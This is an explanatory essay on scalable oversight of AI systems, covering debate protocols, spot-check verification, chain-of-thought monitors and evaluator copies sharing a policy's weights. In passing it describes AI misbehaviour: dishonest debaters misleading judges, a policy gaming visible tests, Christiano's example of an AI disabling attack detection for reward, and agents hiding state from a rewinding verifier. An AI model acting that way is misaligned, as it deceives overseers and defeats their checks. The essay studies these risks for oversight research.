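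For a procedure of T steps, the honest side, whether Alice or Bob, needs time of order T log T. The judge needs a fixed number of oracle calls however long the procedure is. Even unlimited computing doesn't help the dishonest side, because each written step has to follow from the ones it relies on, and Bob can find one that doesn't. Bob can therefore be much weaker than Alice, but still has to be able to repeat about as much work as the procedure contains, which the single-call evaluator in the database case can't do.

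In this protocol, the debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each debater, none of which has access to what the others have heard. With a language model, removing the earlier messages from the context creates such a copy. This separation makes it hard for a debater to keep a lie consistent across its copies.

In a hypothetical example of the written procedure, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher asks Alice to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

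Human raters disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat their answers as random, which gives a dishonest debater a new way to mislead the judge. Over 10,000 steps, Alice could shift every probability by a hundredth of a percentage point in the same direction. Each error would be too small to notice on its own, but in a bad case they could add up to a large change in the conclusion. The theorem therefore includes a number K that limits how much the final probability can move when the oracle's probabilities move slightly. The number of oracle calls the judge needs is proportional to K², so the protocol reduces the number of judgments only if K is well below the square root of T.

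The number of judgments is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with T. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples of human judgment for one disputed step. Some of this comes from loose bounds in the proof, and the computer-checked version uses different constants. The theorem describes how the required resources grow, and doesn't estimate how much work a human review team would have to do.

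Writing the argument also takes a lot of work. For a code change, Alice would have to document how and why each piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The theorem applies only to work that a person with enough time could verify by reading the entire record. It does not cover a system, such as Leike's hypothetical drug designer, that reaches correct answers but cannot produce such a record.

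### Estimating where the flaw is

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to short, recursive arguments and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then picks a part where she claims Bob's probability is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a small claim, which a human judges.

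Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, and only if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, so she earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Bob is like a code reviewer who can't find a bug but refuses to approve a complicated change until its author supplies enough tests.

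Bob can now respond to an honest author's correct argument with slightly pessimistic estimates. If the conclusion needs every part to be true, small doubts about the parts add up to a large doubt about the whole. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts cause at most moderate errors about the conclusion. A long mathematical proof is unstable, since one false step can ruin it. Where part of an argument is unstable in this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof that a computer can check.

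The corrected version of July 2026 changed the definition of stability. When Bob gives probabilities for several parts, his estimate for a later part may depend on how the earlier parts turned out. The original definition considered Bobs whose estimates are nearly right however the earlier parts turned out. The corrected one uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance Bob gives to each part. An argument is now ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in these marginal probabilities change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε.

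An example shows the difference between the original and corrected definitions. An argument has five true pieces of evidence, and its conclusion needs at least three of them to hold. Suppose Bob gives each piece a 10% chance of being false. If the doubts are independent, three or more pieces turn out false less than 1% of the time, and the original definition counts the argument as very stable. But Bob can link the doubts so that pieces always turn out false in threes. Each piece is still false only 10% of the time, yet the conclusion fails in one case out of six. The corrected definition covers this strategy and gives the argument a ρ of 5/3. If the conclusion needs all five pieces, ρ is 5.

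Under the original definition, an argument was stable only if Bob's errors shrank on the way up from the parts to the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ is never below 1 when the parts matter, so errors may grow at every level. The rate of growth determines how many debates a developer has to run before training receives a useful signal, which is on the order of ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With six rounds and five parts in each, the three-out-of-five arguments need about 21 debates, while a recursive debate in which Bob challenges a random part would need about 15,600.

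The theorem also bounds how much computation Bob needs. Bob is a program that may call Alice at every step, so formally Bob is an evaluator built from the policy. According to the paper, Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's, but it amounts to running Alice many times. The corrected proof gives a bound proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η², where q is the number of parts per round, d the number of rounds, n the length of the question and η the precision that the rewards need. With five parts, six rounds, a ρ of 5/3 and fewer than 10% wrong answers, this is about 2 × 10¹³ times n, before a constant factor that the notation omits. This is an upper bound, and a practical estimator might need far less. But it supports using a copy as the evaluator only if the copy has much more inference compute than the policy, which is the reverse of how the database company runs its two systems.

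If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing, so the developer loses useful answers but not safety. The guarantee is an average over questions. The rewards push Alice to answer most questions correctly, but the judge may still favor the wrong side on a particular one.

### Spot checks without an opponent

Every version of debate described so far relies on one of the two systems arguing for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, think it may be unrealistic to assume this, or to assume that the debaters have equal abilities, so they return to a single untrusted prover. They can't do this for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that for some computations of t steps that consult a random oracle, no verifier can check the result with a number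 of oracle calls that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and only has to guard against cheating provers with limited access to the oracle.

When the correct result depends on every answer an oracle gives, two oracles that differ in one randomly chosen answer have different correct results. A verifier who asks only a few questions will almost certainly get the same answers from both. Without an honest opponent to point out the difference, the verifier has to check nearly every answer.

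So Chen and colleagues require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a computation makes 10,000 oracle calls and is 0.01-robust. Its output can then be wrong only if more than 100 of the recorded answers are wrong. The verifier picks calls at random, puts the same questions to the oracle, and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If about 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, 100 checks would miss all of them 37% of the time, and 300 checks would miss them about 5% of the time. The number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε and hardly depends on the length of the computation, so 300 checks would also be enough for ten million calls.

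The following figures, calculated for 10,000 calls, show how much depends on robustness and on having an opponent.

| Situation | Oracle calls the verifier makes |
|---|---|
| An honest opponent names the wrong step | 1 |
| No opponent, robustness 0.01 | about 300 |
| No opponent, robustness 0.001 | about 2,400 |
| No opponent, one wrong answer changes the result | 9,500 |

The last three rows give a 95% chance of catching a false result. The first assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question and an opponent that can go through the entire computation.

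Spot checks work only if the prover can't change its record after learning which calls the verifier picked. In one protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover commits to all questions and answers at the start with a cryptographic fingerprint, proves that this record leads to the claimed output, and then reveals the entries the verifier asks for. This takes on the order of 1/ε checks but is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power. Another of their protocols is secure even against cheaters with unlimited computing power, but it multiplies the number of checks by the number of levels of dependence between calls. An agent usually chooses each call after seeing the result of the previous one, so a chain of 10,000 calls has 10,000 levels, and the protocol then needs no fewer checks than checking every call.

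*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that avoids this trade-off. A verifier who controls the machine running an AI model can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, so the model's reply to one question can't depend on the others. The protocol therefore doesn't need cryptography or the unproven assumptions behind cryptographic security. It again needs about 1/ε checks, and the honest prover's time grows only in proportion to the length of the computation.

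Guan and colleagues tested it on computations that took a majority vote over many calls to a classifier of handwritten digits. For up to 67 million calls, the verifier made about 76 checks, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. That number of checks is enough only if about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result. If 1% were enough to change it (a robustness of 0.01), the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running them directly.

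### Tool calls as oracle calls

An agent's tools fit the definition of an oracle quite well. The agent sends a query to a search engine or a server and receives a reply, but can't see how the reply was produced. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explicitly use their oracle to represent search results, camera and sensor readings, the outputs of other software, and human judgment. Chen and colleagues mention external databases and the web. The theorems can therefore describe a system with tools, which the parity argument in its usual form does not.

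In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters can consult the same oracle. When the oracle represents human judgment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this access as the models' ability, learned in training, to predict what people would answer. No amount of training would let the database company's evaluator predict a server's replies in this way, so the evaluator needs access to the server or a log of its replies. Irving and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, noting that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed.

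Access to the tool may not be enough, because an oracle in these theorems is a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same query, regardless of what was asked before. The company's live systems don't meet this condition, but a log does, since the recorded response to call 212 never changes. Repeating a call could also do damage if the call changes something, so for many tools the log is the only oracle a verifier can safely use.

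Robustness is harder to achieve for tool calls than for human judgments. Chen and colleagues argue that a result which depends on a few human judgments wouldn't mean much anyway, since people make mistakes, and that one can often add redundancy by asking several people and taking the majority. This makes sense for judging the quality of a long report. In the migration, however, a single call might have shown that the old system stores some amounts in cents and others in euros, and all later code might depend on that fact. The result then depends on one of 400 calls, so the company has to check nearly every call or rely on an opponent who can find the right one. Asking the same server ten times adds little, because a misconfigured server may give the same wrong reply each time. The proof would then show only that the agent reported the replies correctly.

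The guarantee from rewinding fails if the prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. This matters for agents in particular, because they can leave information in a notes file, in a database or with another copy of the model. To rewind the database agent, the company would have to restore all 12 copies, the notes file and anything else the agent can write to. A virtual machine could make this possible for files on the company's own computers, but not for the payment provider's server.

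### Specified tasks and trained debaters

All of these protocols check whether someone carried out a given computation correctly. The computation can include human judgment and can be written as instructions in ordinary language, but somebody has to supply it. The question "Is this code change safe to deploy?" doesn't specify a procedure for answering it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow Alice to propose one, together with a step-by-step justification that Bob can attack. The result then depends on human judgments about the procedure. If people would wrongly approve a procedure that omits testing refunds, even after careful reading, an honest debater can't use the protocol to show that the procedure is bad.

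The agent's own run is the one computation in the database case that the company could specify completely. The specification would include the weights, the scaffold, the random numbers and the replies from the agent's tools. A proof about the run would establish that this agent produces the submitted code from these replies. It would expose a forged log or a secretly substituted model, but it would not show that the migration is correct, because the agent may have followed its program perfectly and still written a flawed one.

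The debate theorems also show only that good strategies exist. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would find them, as it had in Go. The rules of prover-estimator debate reward correct answers at an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds nearly the best reply to it. To come close to this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. Their proof constructs a good Bob by gradual correction, but a developer couldn't run the construction, because each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which a developer who needs a debate doesn't have.

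## What an evaluator gains and loses by sharing the weights

Most of the theorems about debate and proofs hold for any two programs with enough computing power, whether or not they run on the same weights. Shared weights could still help an evaluator when the finished work leaves out information needed to judge it, because a copy of the model that produced the work may be better able than another model to supply that information.

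### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI for original art. An overseer who sees only the painting may be unable to tell whether it is original, because that depends on which existing works the AI drew on. If the AI looked at other paintings in an external memory while it worked, the overseer can check which ones. But the AI may have memorized features of a particular painting during training, and Christiano expected that extracting this information from the weights would require new techniques.

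An evaluator copy has memorized the same paintings as the policy, so it might recognize an imitation that another model would miss. It has no such advantage with works the policy found while painting. In the database case, the agent may have taken a currency conversion function from its training data or from a web page it opened in hour three. A copy might recognize a function from the training data, but it would need the browsing log to trace one to the web page.

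In other cases, shared weights don't help at all. *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry by jessicat (2016), gives an example with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers believe that SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, is such a function. Suppose a human wants a string that SHA-256 produces from, say, a 100-bit input starting with 111. The agent picks such an input, applies the function and hands over the result. An overseer who sees only the result can't distinguish it from a random string, even if the overseer is much more intelligent than the agent. A copy of the agent can't either, because the chosen input was in the agent's context and not in its weights.

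Here the agent can reveal the input, and the overseer can check it immediately. In the second version of the example, the human wants a string that does not come from an input of this kind, so the agent should pick one at random, but it has no way to show that it did. According to a comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of the entry, the first version allows a short proof that the output is good, while the second allows only a short proof that it is bad. The problem is then how to get an agent to volunteer that proof. The safety of a code change is usually more like the second version, because one failing test can prove that the migration has a flaw, but no short document proves that it has none.

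According to jessicat, an overseer that is more intelligent than the agent loses its advantage because the agent, while choosing its output, may have thoughts that never occur to the overseer. The obvious remedy is to show the overseer those thoughts as well as the output, but then the overseer has to understand how the agent thinks.

One reader of Christiano's work questioned how an agent could come to understand more than its overseer, since in Christiano's training scheme the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. Christiano answered that training adjusts the agent's weights until its actions turn out well, and in the process the agent learns a great deal about the world that nobody has written down. The overseer can study the same data, but there is no guarantee that its explicit reasoning will recover everything the agent learned.

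Christiano's example was an AI that protects its owner's computers and receives a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. It might learn to disable whatever would reveal an attack. An overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not recognize the harmless-looking sequence that does this. The reader suggested giving low scores to actions the overseer doesn't understand, or asking the agent for an explanation. Christiano replied that giving low scores to these actions would exclude some that work well for reasons that are hard to discover, which would make the AI less useful than its competitors. The agent's explanation may also leave out why the action is bad.

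This reply contains the best argument for using a copy as the evaluator, although Christiano wasn't making that argument. The copy's weights contain whatever the agent learned in training. But the copy may not use this knowledge when asked for a critique, and it lacks anything the agent learned afterwards.

Christiano later tried to define how well-informed an overseer would have to be. In his definition, an overseer dominates an agent if an outsider who heard both the overseer's estimate of a quantity and the estimate implied by the agent's behavior would always go with the overseer's. Christiano hoped that an overseer only slightly more powerful than the agent could meet this standard. The database company's evaluator does not meet it, despite having the same weights as the agent, because an outsider should trust the agent more about anything that only the agent's tool calls revealed.

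### When a copy predicts the policy's output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that shared weights can completely remove one source of error. They study monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final output. X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, O is the output, and Y is the attribute the monitor looks for, such as whether a program passes the tests its author could see but doesn't solve the task in general.

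The monitor is given X and Z and has to predict Y. An ideal monitor would have the probability π(O | X, Z) that the policy produces each output O after this prompt and reasoning, and the correct judgment g(Y | X, O) of each output. It would average the judgments over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. A real monitor has only an approximation q of the policy and an approximation v of the correct judgment.

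The theorem measures how far apart two probability distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ r), which is the average of log(p/r) when outcomes occur with probabilities p. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If ε is the average divergence between the ideal monitor's verdict and the real monitor's, then

ε ≤ E[D(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[D(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))]

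and the real monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal monitor's. Anwar and colleagues call the first term the information gap. It is large if the monitor misjudges what the policy will do after this reasoning. The second term, the elicitation error, is large if the monitor would misjudge the output even after seeing it.

The two terms come from considering a monitor that predicts the output and the attribute together. The probability of a pair is the probability of the output times the probability of the attribute given that output. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence for pairs is exactly the sum of the two terms. The actual monitor reports only the attribute, and dropping the output can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the formula has "≤" rather than "=". If the monitor predicts with the policy itself, then q = π, every ratio π/q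 is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the information gap is zero for any policy.

In a hypothetical example, after a certain piece of reasoning, a policy has a 70% chance of writing a program that passes only the visible tests and a 30% chance of writing an honest one. A monitor built from another model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 40% and 60%. It therefore predicts an honest program and is right 30% of the time, while the ideal monitor is right 70% of the time. The information gap is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. For a gap of this size, the theorem allows a loss of up to 61 percentage points, and the actual loss is 40.

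A copy of the policy predicts that 70% of programs will be dishonest and 30% honest, so its information gap is zero. But if the copy accepts half of the dishonest programs as honest, it assigns dishonesty a probability of only 35%. Like the other monitor, it then predicts an honest program and is right only 30% of the time. Its elicitation error lowers its accuracy by exactly as much as the information gap lowered the other monitor's.

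The information gap disappears only if the copy has the same inputs as the policy, because π and q in the formula both depend on the same X and Z. Suppose the database agent has read a table showing that the old system stores amounts in cents, and is 99% likely to write code that divides them by 100. A copy that hasn't seen the table might put that probability at 50%. The information gap is then about 0.64, more than three times the gap for the other model in the first example, even though the copy and the policy have identical weights. For an agent, X would have to include the results of all earlier tool calls and whatever the agent has read from its notes file.

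The theorem also applies only if the copy is used to predict what the agent will do next. If the company shows the copy the agent's reasoning and asks whether anything looks suspicious, the question is a new prompt, and the reply isn't a prediction. To make q equal to π, the company would have to let the copy continue from the agent's exact prompt and reasoning, collect several outputs, and have them judged. The judging is still subject to the elicitation error.

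Anwar and colleagues assume that the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, so their theorem doesn't cover Christiano's example of a painting's originality, which depends on more than those. An evaluator that already has the finished code doesn't need to predict it, so under this assumption only the elicitation error matters. The result supports evaluator copies most clearly when the output doesn't exist yet, for instance when a monitor has to stop an agent before its next action. Even for monitors that read only the reasoning, Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger of the two errors with current models. They suggest reducing it with a more capable monitor, more inference compute, and better ways of eliciting the judgment they want, none of which requires the policy's weights.

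### Shared mistakes

A copy resembles the policy, which lets it predict the policy but also makes it likely to repeat the policy's mistakes. Some mistakes are slips caused by the randomness in how a model picks its words. A second attempt would probably avoid these, and a copy may well catch them. Other mistakes are misconceptions that the weights make likely every time. If a model has learned that every currency has two decimal places, the agent will convert yen incorrectly, since yen have none, and the evaluator copy will probably approve the conversion.

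Two good models will agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a measure of shared mistakes has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82%. If they actually do so on 94%, their similarity is 0.67, because 94% is two thirds of the way from 82% to 100%. The second model is then wrong on 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

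Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. To test whether AI judges favor models that resemble them, they had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions from 14 fields, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They applied the measure to the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

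All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

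Better models tend to resemble good judges, so accuracy explains part of the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. A judge that is too generous to similar models will be least useful for checking its own copy, because those are the mistakes it is most likely to accept. The same study also tested training across 12 pairs of models and found that a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more on tasks where the two differed more.

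A company could use another developer's model as its evaluator, but this may help less than it used to. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable.

### Self-verification and verification by other families

If a judge favors similar models, it should be worst at checking its own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku, factual questions and graduate-level science. Each verifier saw a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned in writing, and accepted or rejected the solution. Lu and colleagues compared how models checked their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

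They measured what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. The verifier's accuracy would have been misleading, because a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate if the solver is right 95% of the time, but its gain is zero. The gain estimates how much results would improve if a developer had the solver try again until the verifier accepts. It predicted the actual improvement well in a test with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem.

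Self-verification produced the smallest gain and verification across families the largest. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. Compared with less accurate solvers, they accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Solving ability therefore carried over to checking, as the parity argument assumes, but mainly to checking the work of models from other families.

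There are at least two possible explanations. The first is that models accept solutions that resemble what they would have written. In 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions and produced smaller gains the more similar the two models' solutions were. The second is that the strongest models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model would then find little that the first one missed. The difference matters to an evaluator because, if the second explanation is right, a copy with new tools or information could still find a good deal, since it would not be repeating the same check.

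Verification also helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Self-verification added little on any of these tasks. All verifiers worked without tools, on single problems and with limited output, so the results are better evidence about the weights than about what an agent that can run code could check.

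Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares letting a model select the best of its own candidate answers with letting a panel of models from other families select from the same candidates. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers, the panel chose better on all seven benchmarks. The same was true when a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote them and the panel had only two members, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5.

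The panel in this comparison has more members as well as different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. But the panel with the two peers also beat self-consistency, a majority vote among the Qwen3 model's own answers, by 8.3 percentage points on olympiad problems and by 2.6 on graduate-level science questions. Sampling one model many times therefore did not match consulting other models. Where the models already solved nearly every problem, the panel with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the author only tied with the majority vote.

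### Surprise as a sign of error

A simpler test needs no judgment from the second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds each token. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_v(token))

where p_v is the probability that the second model, the verifier, gives to each token after the ones before it. If the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10. A high score means that the verifier would have been unlikely to write this answer. In an example, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The answer is wrong by a year but the model is confident, so its own uncertainty gives no warning. The second model finds "1942" improbable.

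One baseline in this experiment is in effect an evaluator copy. Gorbett and Jana computed the same score with the first model reading its own answer, and a second copy would produce an identical result. They report how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | The model's own surprise | Another model's surprise |
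|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, many subjects (MMLU) | 0.607 | 0.727 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.533 | 0.623 |
| Trivia without reference text | 0.687 | 0.750 |

It makes sense that a copy does badly here. The first model always output the token it gave the highest probability, so a copy rarely gives any of those tokens a low probability.

In every pair, however, the verifier was also at least as accurate as the model it read. In one of the most successful pairs, both models had 7 billion parameters, but the verifier answered 72% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the other model 56%. Across all pairs on these questions, a larger lead in accuracy made no clear difference to how well the verifier's surprise worked, which suggests that different training was enough. On trivia with a reference text, a larger lead did help, probably because the verifier needs knowledge that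 the first model lacks. When two models of nearly equal accuracy had the same gaps in knowledge, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.847.

Surprise is also a weaker signal than the verifier's own solution. On the mathematics problems, Gorbett and Jana had the verifier solve each problem itself, then compared the two answers. In pairs where the verifier was clearly more accurate, this method scored 0.898, against 0.623 for surprise alone. Having the verifier solve the problem improved the result more than replacing the copy with another model did.

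### Facts a model recognizes but can't recall

The case for evaluator copies is stronger for factual knowledge, since models often recognize a correct answer that they couldn't have given. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how this happens by training eight open models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, with ten paraphrases of each. After each round of training, they asked the models to state the fact and, separately, to say whether a given statement of it was true.

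All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher point. The premise that evaluating is easier than producing therefore held here for a single set of weights. It also held for GPT 5.4 on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

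These numbers seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that self-verification hardly helps, especially with facts. But Davidson and colleagues created the wrong scores by altering the correct ones, while in self-verification the model produced the wrong answer itself, usually because it judged that answer plausible. The 88% is therefore probably too optimistic for a copy that has to reject its own model's mistakes.

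Models are particularly weak at rejecting outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that a fact had a new answer, the models soon gave only the new answer. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new answer and the old. The training had not marked the old answer as false, and real updates seldom do either. Leading models showed a milder form of this weakness with the weekly American song charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given rank if it had held that rank a week earlier or later.

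If the payment provider in the database case has renamed a field, an agent that read the old documentation may use the old name. An evaluator copy could approve that name even if the shared weights encode the new one. Giving the evaluator the current documentation would probably help more than giving it different weights.

Models from different developers also share errors. On historical stock prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both more than 90% accurate, but their failures coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. A second model can still add a lot. If each model fails on 10% of questions, both would fail on 1% by chance. At twice that rate, both fail on 2%, so the second model correctly answers four out of five questions that the first gets wrong.

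### Evaluators fine-tuned as critics

Developers often train an evaluator for its job, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. If they start from the policy's weights, this training changes them, so the evaluator is no longer an exact copy. The theorem about the information gap then no longer guarantees that the gap is zero, though it may remain small. Anwar and colleagues suggest training a monitor on samples of the policy's prompts, reasoning and outputs, which could also shrink the gap by teaching a different model to predict the policy.

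Further training can change a model a great deal. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its further-trained version as separate families because they often behave so differently. Training the Qwen3 models for reasoning made them much better at verifying solutions from other families, but they accepted more of their own wrong solutions than before. A model trained as a critic might turn out differently, since that training was not meant to produce critics.

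Training a critic also doesn't necessarily remove the mistakes it shares with the policy. A critic trained to find faults in thousands of programs, none of which handled yen, may still treat yen as having two decimal places. The two models can also diverge if the developer keeps training the policy after splitting off the critic. Christiano's proposed supervisor, a second output on the planner's own network, avoids this divergence.

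To save money, a company might distill a smaller evaluator by training it on a large model's outputs. Davidson and colleagues compared large, medium and small models from OpenAI and Google and found that distillation weakened the ability to reject incorrect statements more than the ability to accept correct ones. An evaluator needs to reject incorrect statements to catch a flawed migration.

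## Measurements of one model in different scaffolds

A company that does not change its evaluator's weights still has to choose a scaffold to run them in. Public leaderboards give an idea of how much this choice matters, because many of their entries run the same model in different scaffolds.

### Leaderboard results

SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent writes a code change, which counts as a solution if it passes the project's own tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 134 published submissions. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, 29.8 points. It solved 168 problems in the worst of its nine scaffolds and 317 in the best. The top thirty submissions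 on the leaderboard are within 8.8 points of each other.

Part of these gaps is noise. In five cases, the leaderboard had several submissions with the same scaffold and model, and these typically differed by 5.4 points. A range also grows with the number of entries, and nine random draws spread about 2.6 times as far as two on average. If two submissions differ by 5.4 points, chance alone would therefore spread nine over about 14 points, roughly half the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 5.4 points may overstate the noise, because the repeat submissions came at different dates and developers could have changed the scaffold in between. One combination appears three times, with 198, 277 and 314 problems solved.

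Costs can differ far more than accuracy between scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and price of running models on a range of agent benchmarks. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialized scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold per year, so this saving equals roughly two years of price declines. For a company that wants to check every code change, the difference could determine how much checking it can afford.

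Gundlach and colleagues also examined whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in accuracy. The benchmark and the price of the run together explained about half of the variation, and adding the scaffold to these improved the prediction more than adding the model did. However, the data covered 18 frontier models, and models would have explained more if the sample had included much weaker ones. Liu and colleagues found that the model mattered somewhat more than the scaffold on SWE-bench. They fitted each score as the sum of a contribution from the model and one from the scaffold, and the models' contributions ranged over 47.9 points, compared with 37.6 for the scaffolds.

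### Interaction between models and scaffolds

If a scaffold added the same number of points to every model, anyone could measure its contribution once and subtract it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took two scaffolds, s₁ and s₂, and two models, m₁ and m₂, and calculated

[score(s₁, m₁) − score(s₂, m₁)] − [score(s₁, m₂) − score(s₂, m₂)]

The interaction is zero if one scaffold has the same advantage over the other with both models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the EPAM AI/Run scaffold solved 95 more problems than the SWE-agent scaffold. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it solved 51 more, so the interaction is 44 problems. When Liu and colleagues compared EPAM AI/Run with a third scaffold, Agentless, the better scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one for GPT-4o. Six of the nine interactions they tested remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

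A company that measures how much performance one model loses in its evaluator's scaffold therefore can't assume that the next model will lose the same amount. It has to measure again whenever it changes the weights.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far different scaffolds agree about which models are better. They analyzed nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine HAL benchmarks. For two scaffolds that run the same models on the same n tasks, their measure is

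r = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n)

The variance σ²_M measures how much models differ in ways that persist across scaffolds and tasks. σ²_IM measures how much they differ in which tasks suit them, σ²_MA measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The models rank almost identically across scaffolds when r is close to 1, but when r is close to 0, a model's rank in one scaffold is little help in predicting its rank in another.

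On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, r was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), so the variation the scaffolds disagree on was 5.6 times as large as the variation they agree on. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code of scientific papers, r was 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and the ratio was about one sixth. Both estimates are uncertain because HAL ran only two or three scaffolds per benchmark.

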